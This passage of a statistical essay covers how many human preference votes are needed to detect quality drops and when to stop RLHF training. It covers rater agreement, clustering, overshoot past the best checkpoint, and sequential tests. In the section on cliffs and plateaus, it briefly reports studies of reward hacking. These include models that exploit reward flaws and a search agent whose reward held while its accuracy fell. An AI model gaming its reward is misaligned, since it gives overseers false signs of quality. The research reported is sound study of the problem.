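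The definition based on votes is usually the right one for a stopping decision, because the check is meant to show whether people like the answers less. The error-free definition suits a team that sets its limit by expert judgment, for example about factual mistakes that ordinary raters often miss. Even then, the multiplier accounts only for independent errors, not for mistakes that raters share.

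### How often raters agree

Agreement in Stiennon's project ranged from about 65% to about 85%. It was lowest when the least proficient labelers made the hardest comparisons, between two summaries sampled from the same RL-trained model, and highest when the most proficient labelers compared a model's summary with a human-written one. A stop check is closer to the hard case because it compares neighbouring checkpoints, which are nearly the same model.

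More recent figures mostly fall in the same range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The study also reports a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.428. When both verdicts are equally common, kappa equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so its inverse is the multiplier. Kappa was 0.50 for reports on law and regulation and 0.35 for those on the arts, which gives multipliers of 2.0 and 2.9.

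*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, found 70.8% agreement among experts who compared a model's work with a human professional's. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Average agreement was lowest, at 57.6%, in *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional conversations. That study had only three raters, two of whom agreed with each other just 49% of the time, so other raters could easily produce a very different average.

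These figures also depend on how a study treats ties. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, while *GDPval* counted half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other picked a side. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were of this kind. When both people picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68, equivalent to about 84% agreement. The study excluded a sixth person who agreed less with the others, which probably raised the figure a little. The vote counts here leave out ties, so the relevant figure is the agreement when both people picked a side.

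| Comparison | Agreement | Multiplier if disagreement is error | Votes for a true 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, easiest case (Stiennon) | 85% | 1.4 | 880 |
| Chat answers, both raters pick a side (*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*) | 84% | 1.5 | 910 |
| Summaries, final evaluations (Stiennon) | 73% | 2.2 | 1,340 |
| Research reports (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*) | 71.4% | 2.3 | 1,440 |
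| Professional tasks, ties count half (*GDPval*) | 70.8% | 2.4 | 1,490 |
| Summaries, hardest case (Stiennon) | 65% | 3.3 | 2,060 |
| Emotional conversations (*AttuneBench*) | 57.6% | 6.6 | 4,070 |

*Multipliers and votes are own calculations, rounded. If a drop means a lower share of raters' votes, every row takes 618 votes.*

Raters also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had originally called an answer only slightly better, they chose it again 17 times out of 29, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency rather than from stable differences in taste.

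Removing a few bad raters is unlikely to solve the problem of disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for inconsistent judgments on similar prompts in two preference datasets and concluded that the typical annotator was routinely inconsistent. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the workers with lower agreement rates, their reward model did not become more accurate.

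### More prompts or more raters per prompt?

Having several people judge each pair can reduce the noise in votes. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common verdict of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% that the model with a constant error rate predicts (own calculation). But this requires three votes per pair, and those votes could have gone to three different prompts.

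Two votes on the same prompt partly repeat each other. Let r be the correlation between them. With k votes on each of N prompts, the variance of the observed win rate near an even split is

(1/(4N)) × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Collecting more votes per prompt reduces only the second term. For a given precision, a team that collects k votes per prompt needs 1 + (k − 1)r times as many votes in total as a team that collects one per prompt. When the win rate is 50%, r equals 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate. At 73% agreement, r is 0.46, so collecting three votes per prompt requires 1.92 times as many votes in total.

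| Votes per prompt | Prompts | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 618 | 618 |
| 2 | 451 | 903 |
| 3 | 396 | 1,190 |
| 5 | 351 | 1,760 |

*Own calculation for a 5-point drop in raters' votes at 73% agreement.*

If the goal is an error-free verdict, a team that replaces every three votes on a prompt with their majority needs 1.86 times as many votes as it would with one vote per prompt (own calculation, same agreement rate). Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for comparing the accuracy of two classifiers with noisy labels. They find that a fixed budget is best spent on one label each for as many examples as possible.

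This assumes that new prompts are free. If a new prompt costs c_prompt, including the two answers, and each vote costs c_vote, the best number of votes per prompt is about

k = √((c_prompt / c_vote) × (1 − r)/r)

At 73% agreement, a second vote per prompt is worthwhile when a new prompt costs more than 1.7 times as much as a vote, and a third when it costs more than 5.1 times as much (own calculation). A team training a chatbot usually has plenty of prompts and can generate answers cheaply, so one vote per prompt is best. Expert tasks can differ. On *GDPval*, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to grade a model's attempt. If making a new prompt takes as long as doing the task, it costs 3.7 times as much as a vote, and two votes per prompt would be best.

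Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, seem to recommend the opposite. They find that even 5 to 10 ratings per item are too few for many common metrics, and that up to 100 can be worthwhile within a fixed budget. They fitted statistical models to existing datasets of human ratings and used the fitted models to simulate a near-perfect AI model and a slightly worse one. They measured how reliably a test could tell the two apart as they used fewer items with more ratings each.

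The recommendations differ because they are based on different measurements. One of their main metrics, mean absolute error, is the distance between a model's average rating of an item and people's average rating. With few ratings, even a perfect model shows a substantial error, because both averages are noisy and an absolute value can't be negative. Adding ratings per item reduces this inflated error, whereas adding items only makes the estimate of it more precise. A win rate avoids this problem because stray votes in opposite directions cancel out.

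Homan and colleagues also tested a metric closer to a preference vote, the share of items on which one model comes nearer to the human average than the other. For this metric, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. That may not hold generally, because a later study by some of the same researchers found that the same kind of metric did best with 100 ratings per item on two of its three datasets. Neither study had people choose directly between two answers, but in that case the variance formula determines how best to divide ratings among items.

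### Many votes from the same rater

Votes aren't independent if the same people cast many of them, even when each prompt gets only one vote. A rater who likes long answers will keep voting for the wordier checkpoint, and the tenth such vote adds less information than the first. Showing the answers in random order prevents a habit of picking the left-hand answer from favouring either checkpoint, but it doesn't correct for a preference for length.

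If each rater casts m votes and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater, the number of votes needed grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The formula is the same as for repeated votes on a prompt, but here ρ depends on how much raters' personal win rates differ. If these average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ρ is 0.05²/0.25 = 0.01. With a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 0.04.

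Even such small correlations matter when each rater casts many votes. With 50 votes per rater, the design effect is 1.5 for ρ = 0.01 and 3.0 for ρ = 0.04, which raises the number of votes needed from 618 to about 920 or 1,830. A team that ignores this also has a false alarm rate of 9% or 17% instead of the planned 5% (own calculation).

However many votes it casts, a panel of R raters gives no more information than R/ρ independent votes. For 12 raters and ρ = 0.04, the limit is 300 votes, which is enough to detect a drop of about 7 points but not a smaller one. Spreading the votes over more people works better. With 10 votes from each rater, the design effect at ρ = 0.04 is only 1.4. The correction isn't needed if the team cares only about this panel's opinions, but the panel usually represents a much larger group of users.

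Uneven workloads increase the design effect. If one person casts 300 of 600 votes and 30 others cast 10 each, it is 2.5 at ρ = 0.01, compared with 1.2 if all 31 cast the same number (own calculation).

Lee tested whether Chatbot Arena votes on the same prompt were correlated, and found that allowing for such correlation changed the standard errors by less than 0.1% for nearly all pairs of models. But over 99.9% of the prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models, so almost no votes could be correlated in this way. The result doesn't show whether votes by the same rater are correlated, which matters more for a paid panel.

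Lee also calculated how correlation would affect the number of votes if all of them belonged to a single cluster:

| Correlation ρ | One cluster, 26 votes needed | One cluster, 1,051 votes needed | 50 votes per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.002 | 1.117 | 1.005 |
| 0.001 | 1.025 | out of reach | 1.049 |
| 0.01 | 1.329 | out of reach | 1.490 |

*Multipliers on the number of votes. The one-cluster columns are from Lee, for 90% power. The last column is an own calculation from the design effect.*

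Votes from a single cluster are never worth more than 1/ρ independent votes, however many are collected. At ρ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000, so a check that needs 1,051 independent votes can't succeed. Treating all votes as one cluster is far too pessimistic for ordinary differences between raters, which average out as the team adds people, but it suits a disturbance that affects everyone at once, such as a confusing new instruction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis to test and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference ranking.

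The best evidence on clustering by rater comes from ratings of single texts. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two models using a dataset in which the same raters had judged comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The number of ratings needed to detect the worse model by its accuracy rose from 500 when the simulation ignored the batches to 2,500 when it kept them. They tried only a few sample sizes, so the true factor could be anywhere between 2 and 10. For some other metrics, the number of ratings needed only doubled.

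Preference votes are probably less correlated than this. A strict rater gives everything low ratings, but strictness cancels out when the rater chooses between two answers. The remaining correlation comes from each rater's taste for whatever distinguishes the checkpoints, such as length or a more flattering tone.

A team can estimate ρ from its own votes by comparing the spread of raters' win rates with the spread expected from chance. One check rarely provides enough data. With 20 raters and 50 votes each, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and a ρ of 0.01 raises it only to about 8.7, which is too small a difference to measure reliably with 20 people (own calculation). It therefore makes sense to record which rater cast each vote from the first check onwards and pool the estimates across checks.

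### When raters change during a run

Raters' criteria can also shift gradually between checks as the team hires new raters and existing ones gain experience. Stiennon and colleagues call this labeler drift. It could make a model appear to get better or worse when only the raters have changed.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators marked passages they found annoying, in two batches. One annotator's rate for papers from 2026 rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day, but was flat within each batch. The passages appeared in random order, so the shift affected all groups of papers alike and distorted comparisons between groups less than the absolute rates.

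The same reasoning favours direct votes between checkpoints, because one rater judges both answers together and a change in general strictness has little effect. Drift is a bigger problem when a team measures each checkpoint against a common opponent at different times and then compares the win rates. Drift can still affect direct votes if raters' tastes change. For example, if they tire of long answers, a wordy checkpoint that would have won in the first week may lose in the fifth.

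Attention can vary even within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines an image dataset in which each crowd worker labelled 200 images in a row. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably during the session. One worker improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The study selected three workers with clear changes of this kind, so it doesn't show how common such changes are.

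Inattentive votes express no preference, so they raise the number of votes needed under either definition of a drop. If a share f of the votes is random, the visible drop shrinks to 1 − f of its true size, and the number of votes needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f)². With 10% random votes, the increase is 23%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Keeping that share of random votes would raise the number needed by 40% (own calculation).

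To guard against drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between summaries from a fixed early model and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often labelers preferred the model's summaries would suggest that the labelers had changed. The rate stayed relatively constant, within noise.

How reassuring this is depends on the number of votes, which is not reported. With 100 guard votes in each of two batches, the rate would have to shift by about 18 points for a test to detect the change 80% of the time. Detecting a 5-point shift would take about 1,240 guard votes per batch, more than the number of votes in the check itself. Comparing the first five of ten batches with the last five, with 100 guard votes per batch, lowers the detectable shift to about 8 points (own calculation).

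A stop check could guard against changes in raters' taste with a fixed set of answer pairs from two earlier checkpoints of the same run. These pairs differ in the ways that training is changing the model, so they are more likely than Stiennon's guard to reveal a change in taste that matters for the decision. If the current checkpoint loses and the votes on the fixed pairs have also moved towards the older checkpoint, the team has reason to suspect that its raters have changed.

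## How far past its best point does a run get before votes show it?

The number of votes and raters determines how small a drop in quality a check can detect. A team watching a live run also wants to know how far training will run past its best checkpoint before the drop is detectable. This distance, called the overshoot, depends on how fast quality declines after the peak.

### A nearly flat peak

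In the formula of Gao and colleagues, the gain over the starting model is R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at the best distance, d*:

log d* = α/β − 1, where R(d*) = βd*

At x times the best distance, the gain is βd* × x(1 − log x), so the run has lost this share of its best gain:

1 − x + x log x

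If a run overshoots the peak by a small fraction f, so that x = 1 + f, it loses about f²/2 of the gain. A 10% overshoot loses 0.5%, and a 20% overshoot loses about 2%. α and β determine where the peak lies and how high it is, but the share lost depends only on x.

To turn this into votes, suppose that the reward is measured in Bradley–Terry log-odds and that the best checkpoint beats the starting model 75% of the time. The peak gain is then log 3, or about 1.1. (Gao and colleagues rescaled their gold scores to unit variance, so the heights of their curves don't convert directly into win rates.)

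| d, relative to the best | KL distance, relative to the best | KL distance if the best is 25 | Share of gain lost | Drop against the best checkpoint | Votes to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 30 | 0.5% | 0.13 points | 870,000 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 36 | 2% | 0.5 points | 58,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 56 | 11% | 3 points | 1,750 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 39% | 10 points | 140 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 185 | 100% | 25 points | 25 |

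*Own calculation, rounded, with the standard test and independent votes.*

An overshoot too small to detect does little harm, and serious damage takes few votes to detect. This is partly true by definition, since votes measure both the damage and the team's ability to detect it. The curve also gives an estimate of how much training is wasted before the votes reliably show a decline. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A check with 618 votes, enough to detect a 5-point drop, becomes reliable at about 1.66 d*. By then the run has lost 18% of its gain, and about 40% of its training steps have come after the peak (own calculation). For many teams, the wasted compute will matter more than the slightly worse model.

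These figures depend heavily on the size of the gain. If the best checkpoint beat the starting model 90% of the time, the gain in log-odds would double, and detecting an overshoot to 1.5 d* would take about 440 votes instead of 1,750.

The table also assumes that the reference checkpoint is the best one, which a team can't know in advance. If the reference comes from 0.7 d*, before the peak, the checkpoint at 1.33 d* is still as good as the reference, and 618 votes don't reliably show a drop until about 1.76 d* (own calculation).

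### Cliffs and plateaus

If quality collapses within a few steps, even a short overshoot is harmful. The damage depends on how long the run continues before the next check, so more frequent checks would limit it. More votes wouldn't help much, because 39 are already enough to detect a fall to a 30% win rate.

Finding the last good checkpoint after a sudden collapse also takes few votes, if the team has saved enough checkpoints. Suppose the collapse could lie in any of 16 gaps between saved checkpoints. The team compares the middle checkpoint with the reference, rules out half the gaps and repeats until one gap is left. If a collapsed checkpoint wins 30% of votes against the reference, 68 votes per comparison give a 5% chance of mistaking a good checkpoint for a collapsed one, and a 5% chance of the reverse. The four rounds take about 270 votes in total and pick the wrong gap at most 20% of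 the time (own calculation).

It is less clear how often cliffs occur. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models might deliberately manipulate the reward model, which could cause sudden changes that break their trends. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that earned reward for searching, citing sources and formatting its answers well. Its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training score stayed at about 0.50. The paper dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1302, but its timeline already lists the fall at step 1000. So even with automatic scoring, it can be hard to tell when a decline began.

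*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a more gradual onset. The study reproduced six kinds of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward. It dated the onset of each by when two signals passed their thresholds: the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and the share of high-scoring answers that used the shortcut. It tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common step as the onset. Because the behaviour emerged gradually, it also reported the earliest and latest steps. Onset times varied widely between flaws.

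*SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict the onset of reward hacking before training starts, gives more reason to worry about sudden declines. It notes that a model that rarely uses an exploit at first may discover it during training and quickly come to use it much more often. Runs of the same recipe can also start hacking at different times, so a team can't rely on the step at which its last run went wrong.

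*SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which half of the sampled answers exploit the reward. If raters always reject these answers and otherwise split evenly between the two checkpoints, the exploiting checkpoint's win rate falls below 50% by half the share of exploiting answers. A 50% share therefore produces a 25-point drop, which 25 votes are enough to detect, while a 10% share produces a 5-point drop, which takes 618 votes (own calculation). When an exploit spreads quickly, a team collecting few votes will probably notice it only after it appears in a large share of the answers.

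The decline can also be slow. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models against a cheap language model judge that scored answers on a list of criteria, and had a stronger judge grade the same answers every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was still about 28% at step 600. The decline was larger on science questions, where the score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell 21.5 points by step 600.

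If d grew in proportion to the number of steps, both runs ended at 2.5 to 3 times their best distance, where Gao's formula predicts the loss of at least 79% of the gain. The medical run lost about 3 points, which would be at least 79% of its gain only if training had raised the score by at most about 4 points. The formula may therefore fit some runs much better than others. How far the score falls also depends on the training method. When Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the criteria at each step, the science score fell by 16 to 18 points instead of 21.5.

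Some curves may flatten without falling. Rafailov and colleagues saw little or no decline in their largest model when they trained it with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between chosen and rejected answers. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the number of training comparisons limits the gain, and extra KL distance can't raise that limit, though a real run may still fall below it.

When a run has plateaued, any drop a test detects is a false alarm, and training further wastes only compute. A team that suspects a plateau can use the confidence interval for the win rate to decide whether any remaining improvement is worth paying for. If it isn't, the earliest checkpoint on the plateau is the safest choice because it has changed least from the starting model.

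### Why more votes help so slowly

Near a smooth peak, the drop is proportional to the square of the overshoot, and the number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop. If G is the peak gain in log-odds, the drop is about Gf²/8, and the sample-size formula becomes

n ≈ 99 / (G²f⁴)

The smallest detectable overshoot therefore shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of votes, so halving it takes 16 times as many votes. In the 75% example, 100 votes are enough to detect an overshoot to about 2.1 d*, and 10,000 are enough for one to about 1.3 d* (own calculation, from the full curve).

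Choosing better checkpoints to compare can't get around this in general. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) proves that when measurements are noisy, no method that finds an optimum from function values alone can reduce its error in value faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of measurements. Near a smooth peak, the error in value is proportional to the square of the error in location, so the error in location can't shrink faster than 1/∜T. The paper also presents an algorithm that achieves the 1/√T rate using only yes-or-no comparisons, so numerical scores wouldn't improve the rate.

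### Fitting one curve to all the votes

A team can do better if it knows the shape of the curve, because votes on checkpoints far from the peak then help to locate it. The team can use them to estimate how steeply quality rises on one side and falls on the other. For quadratic functions with Gaussian noise, the comparison-based algorithm in Cauwet and Teytaud's *Noisy Optimization* (2016) reaches an error in value of order 1/N after N measurements, instead of 1/√N. The error in location is then of order 1/√N.

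If raters compare every checkpoint with the starting model, the log-odds of a win under Gao's formula are αd − βd log d. An ordinary logistic regression on d and d log d, without an intercept, estimates α and β, and the estimated peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

If a run has reached 2 d* and the team has spread 1,750 votes evenly over ten checkpoints, the fit estimates d* with a standard error of about 8%. In one direct comparison, the same 1,750 votes would be barely enough to distinguish the best checkpoint from one at 1.5 d*. The fit's advantage is smaller while the run is still near its peak. At 1.2 d*, with ten checkpoints so far, the fit requires about 22,000 votes to show that the curve has turned down, compared with 58,000 for a direct comparison (own calculations, in the 75% example).

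Fitting the wrong formula causes an error that more votes can't remove. Suppose Gao's formula is right but the team fits a quadratic in d, which matched Rafailov's win rates about as well. For the run that reached 2 d*, the estimated peak would then be at about 1.16 d*. Stopping there would lose only about 1% of the gain.

A plateau causes more trouble. If quality follows Gao's curve up to d* and then stays level until 2 d*, the fitted curve still peaks, at about 1.3 d*, and implies that the run has lost 13% of its gain by 2 d* when it has lost nothing (own calculations). A sudden fall in quality would cause a different error, because a smooth curve would spread the fall over the checkpoints around it.

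The choice of formula matters most for predicting a peak that the run hasn't reached yet. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the infinite slope at the origin, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. A smaller model's peak might help predict a larger one's, since Gao's 1.2-billion-parameter and 6-billion-parameter models peaked at almost the same KL distance. But Rafailov's smallest model began to decline much earlier than the larger ones, so this approach may not work for other training methods.

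A fitted curve is probably most useful for choosing which checkpoints to compare. Direct votes between the estimated peak and the latest checkpoint can then show whether the decline is real.

### The winner's measured win rate is too high

Many teams will skip the curve and keep the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate. This is reasonable if every checkpoint has the same number of votes. But the winner's measured win rate will be too high on average, because a checkpoint is more likely to come first if chance raised its measured rate.

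Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each has 200 votes against the same evenly matched opponent. On average, the highest measured win rate will be about 5.4 percentage points too high, or about 3.1 points with 618 votes each (own calculation). If some checkpoints have fewer votes than others, they are more likely to come first by luck.

For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena and got different scores from real votes, so a developer could have raised its score just by keeping the copy that scored higher. Two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates by the developers' internal measures, scored 1097 and 1059. That gap corresponds to a win rate of about 55% for the higher-scoring version (own calculation), though some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

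This bias is especially a problem for a stopping rule because it makes later checkpoints look worse. Suppose the team uses the highest of the ten win rates as its benchmark and tests an eleventh checkpoint against it. If the eleventh is equally good and also has 200 votes, an ordinary test for a difference with a nominal 5% false alarm rate will give a false alarm about 25% of the time (own calculation).

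Fresh votes remove the bias because luck in the first round of voting has no effect on the second. The team uses the old votes only to pick a checkpoint, then has raters compare it directly with the current one and bases the decision on the new votes alone. Adding the old votes would make the estimate look more precise but bring back part of the bias.

### Human votes on snapshots of a run

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected human votes on checkpoints from the same run. They call such comparisons a rigorous way to test a reward model, but slow and expensive, so they also used the cheaper check with two reward models trained on separate halves of the data.

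Crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots at once and picked the better answer at each turn. The researchers discarded choices where the worker was unsure, then used maximum likelihood to turn the wins into Elo scores with error estimates. An Elo score is a Bradley–Terry strength rescaled so that one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. The researchers used the same conversion to turn reward model scores into predicted Elo scores.

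The snapshots improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Part of this gap came from a difference in the conversations rather than from overoptimization. The reward model had scored single answers to conversations written in advance, whereas the crowdworkers' conversations contained the snapshots' own earlier answers. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. Having it pick winners instead of assigning scores made little further difference. A team that sees its reward model's predictions diverge from human votes should therefore check that both refer to the same conversations before concluding that training caused the gap.

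The description of these comparisons gives no vote counts. A typical conversation in the project's training data had about four choices, and at an early stage roughly 20 workers on one platform had produced about 80% of the data. If the snapshot votes were clustered in the same way, error estimates that treat every choice as independent would be too small.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure and reports totals of 10,274 helpfulness votes and 8,135 harmlessness votes for 24 snapshots. If the snapshots were closely matched and the helpfulness votes were independent and spread evenly over all pairs, the difference between two snapshots would have a standard error of about 16 Elo points, or 2.4 percentage points of win rate. A one-sided test would then have 80% power to detect a drop of about 6 percentage points, which in the 75% example means an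 overshoot to 1.7 d* (own calculation). The real votes were probably less informative than this calculation assumes.

Another Anthropic experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests this estimate is about right. With 500 votes for each pair of models, a difference of 22 Elo points in harmlessness was only just significant. The same calculation for three models puts 22 points at about 1.7 standard errors, which is barely enough to be significant in a one-sided test.

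In the *Constitutional AI* votes, harmlessness scores did fall late in training, both for models trained only to be helpful and for models trained to be helpful and harmless. The researchers suspect that the latter became increasingly evasive. The workers whose choices trained the reward model for those models had simply picked the more harmful answer, while workers in the new test were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one. Part of the decline may therefore reflect the change in instructions.

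Neither experiment could locate a peak precisely. The 24 snapshots came from at least four runs, an average of at most six per run, and the best checkpoint could lie anywhere between two of them. The votes were also spread thinly. Detecting a 20% overshoot by direct comparison in the 75% example would take about three times as many votes as *Constitutional AI* collected on both criteria together. Testing ten snapshots of a single run, extending well past the peak, would have been a better use of the budget. With 1,750 votes, that design could have located the best distance to within about 8% if the curve had the right shape.

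## How can a run be tested repeatedly without false alarms?

With the vote counts given so far, each check has a 5% false alarm rate. A team watching a live run checks it many times, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If ten checks each use new votes and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

This figure applies when every checkpoint is exactly as good as the reference. False alarms are rare while a model is still clearly improving on the reference. For example, a checkpoint that truly wins 55% of votes will almost never lose a 618-vote check. False alarms are most likely on a plateau or when the reference is near the peak.

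### How false alarms accumulate

Medical researchers face a milder version of the problem when they test one growing body of data again and again. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) calculated how fast the chance of a false result grows for several kinds of data, including data with two outcomes, like votes. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for normally distributed data:

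| Number of tests | New data for each test | One growing body of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 53% |

*Chance of at least one false alarm at a 5% threshold. The middle column is an own calculation. The last column is from Pocock, for two-sided tests at equal intervals.*

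The last column grows more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. Nine tenths of the data in the tenth test were also in the ninth, so the two results rarely differ much. The chance of a false alarm still approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

People who follow language model leaderboards have the same problem. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and examined their ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of the simulations.

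The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for each check. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in ten checks at 5% requires a false alarm rate of 0.51% per check. This raises z_α from 1.645 to 2.57 and the votes needed per check to detect a 5-point drop from 618 to about 1,160. The number rises slowly with more checks, to about 1,330 for 20 checks and 1,540 for 50 (own calculation).

### Group-sequential designs and alpha spending

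Clinical trials have for decades used a less wasteful remedy, the group-sequential design. Researchers analyse the accumulated data after each group of patients and stop if the p-value falls below a stricter threshold, chosen so that the whole series of tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Pocock's threshold is 0.0158 at each analysis if there are five, and 0.0106 if there are ten.

Pocock illustrates this with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the researchers had planned five looks. At the fifth look, the p-value was below 0.05, which would have been significant in a single test, but above the 0.0158 threshold for five looks. Pocock therefore called the result interesting but inconclusive. Most trials in a survey from the time analysed their data before the end, but 22 of the 38 organizers who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

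Lan and DeMets introduced a more flexible version, called alpha spending, in 1983. Researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm risk they will have used by each stage of the trial, so they don't have to fix the exact number and timing of the analyses. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes a long debate about how best to divide the 5% between stages. By around 2000, most trial statisticians had come to favour conservative rules such as O'Brien and Fleming's, which require very strong evidence early on and save most of the 5% for later.

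It also makes sense to keep most of the false-alarm allowance for later checks in a training run, because a decline is less likely early on. If each check uses new votes, the chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the false-alarm rates for the individual checks. Suppose a team allows a rate of 0.2% for each of the first five checks and 0.8% for each of the next five. With 1,060 votes per check, it has 65% power to detect a 5-point drop in the early checks and 80% in the later ones. This takes about 100 fewer votes per check than an even split with 80% power throughout (own calculation).

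A run without a planned end needs thresholds that keep getting stricter. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) shows that no constant threshold can work for a test of unlimited length, although the threshold can come arbitrarily close to constant. One simple schedule gives check k a false alarm rate of 5% divided by k(k + 1), so the rates never total more than 5%, however long the run lasts. With this schedule, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 1,730 votes at the tenth check and 2,450 at the fiftieth (own calculation).

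The thresholds from clinical trials don't apply directly to training runs, because a trial tests one treatment throughout, while each check of a run tests a different model. Each check uses new votes, so false alarms accumulate at the faster rate in the table. If a team used Pocock's threshold of 0.0106 for ten separate checks, its chance of a false alarm would be 10% instead of 5%.

Adding up all the votes since the start, as a trial does, would solve this problem but could hide a recent decline. Suppose the first five checkpoints each win 55% of 200 votes against the reference, and the sixth wins only 45%. The combined win rate is still 53%. Group-sequential methods work within a single check, where all the votes compare the same two checkpoints. A team can look at the first few hundred votes and stop collecting them if the answer is already clear.

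### Wald's sequential test

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test that allows a look after every vote, called the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two specific hypotheses, for example that the current checkpoint wins 50% of votes and that it wins 45%. The test keeps track of how much more likely the votes so far are under the second hypothesis than under the first. This ratio starts at 1, and each vote multiplies it:

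- A loss for the current checkpoint multiplies it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1.
- A win multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

The team signals a drop if the ratio reaches an upper limit and clears the checkpoint if the ratio falls to a lower limit. Wald's approximate limits are power/α and (1 − power)/(1 − α), where α is the false alarm rate. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, these are 16 and 0.21.

The test needs about 380 votes on average if the win rate has fallen to 45% and 270 if it is still 50%, compared with 618 for a fixed-size check (own calculation). Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer votes on average at either win rate.

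The saving is larger when a team holds the whole run to a 5% false alarm rate. With ten checks at a 0.51% false alarm rate each, clearing an unharmed checkpoint takes about 310 votes on average instead of 1,160. A checkpoint with a 5-point drop takes about 740 (own calculation). The stricter false alarm rate mostly raises the upper limit, which an unharmed checkpoint rarely approaches.

Manufacturers used the test for quality control during the Second World War, but clinical trials rarely did. The test always ends eventually, although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that trials may have rarely used it because it would never end if the true effect lay between the two hypotheses. At a win rate of about 47.5%, the hardest case, the version with a 5% false alarm rate takes about 430 votes on average (own calculation). An individual test can run much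 longer, so a team needs enough raters on call, and it has to receive their votes as they come in.

### A pooled test by betting

Wald's test starts again from 1 at each check, so it never combines weak signs of a decline from successive checkpoints. A pooled test carries the evidence from one check to the next. Statisticians now usually build one by imagining a gambler who bets against the current checkpoint. The gambler's wealth is called an e-process.

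1. Before the first check, the team fixes a reference checkpoint and gives the gambler a wealth of 1.
2. Before each vote, the gambler stakes a share b of the current wealth on a loss for the current checkpoint. The share may depend on earlier votes but not on the coming one.
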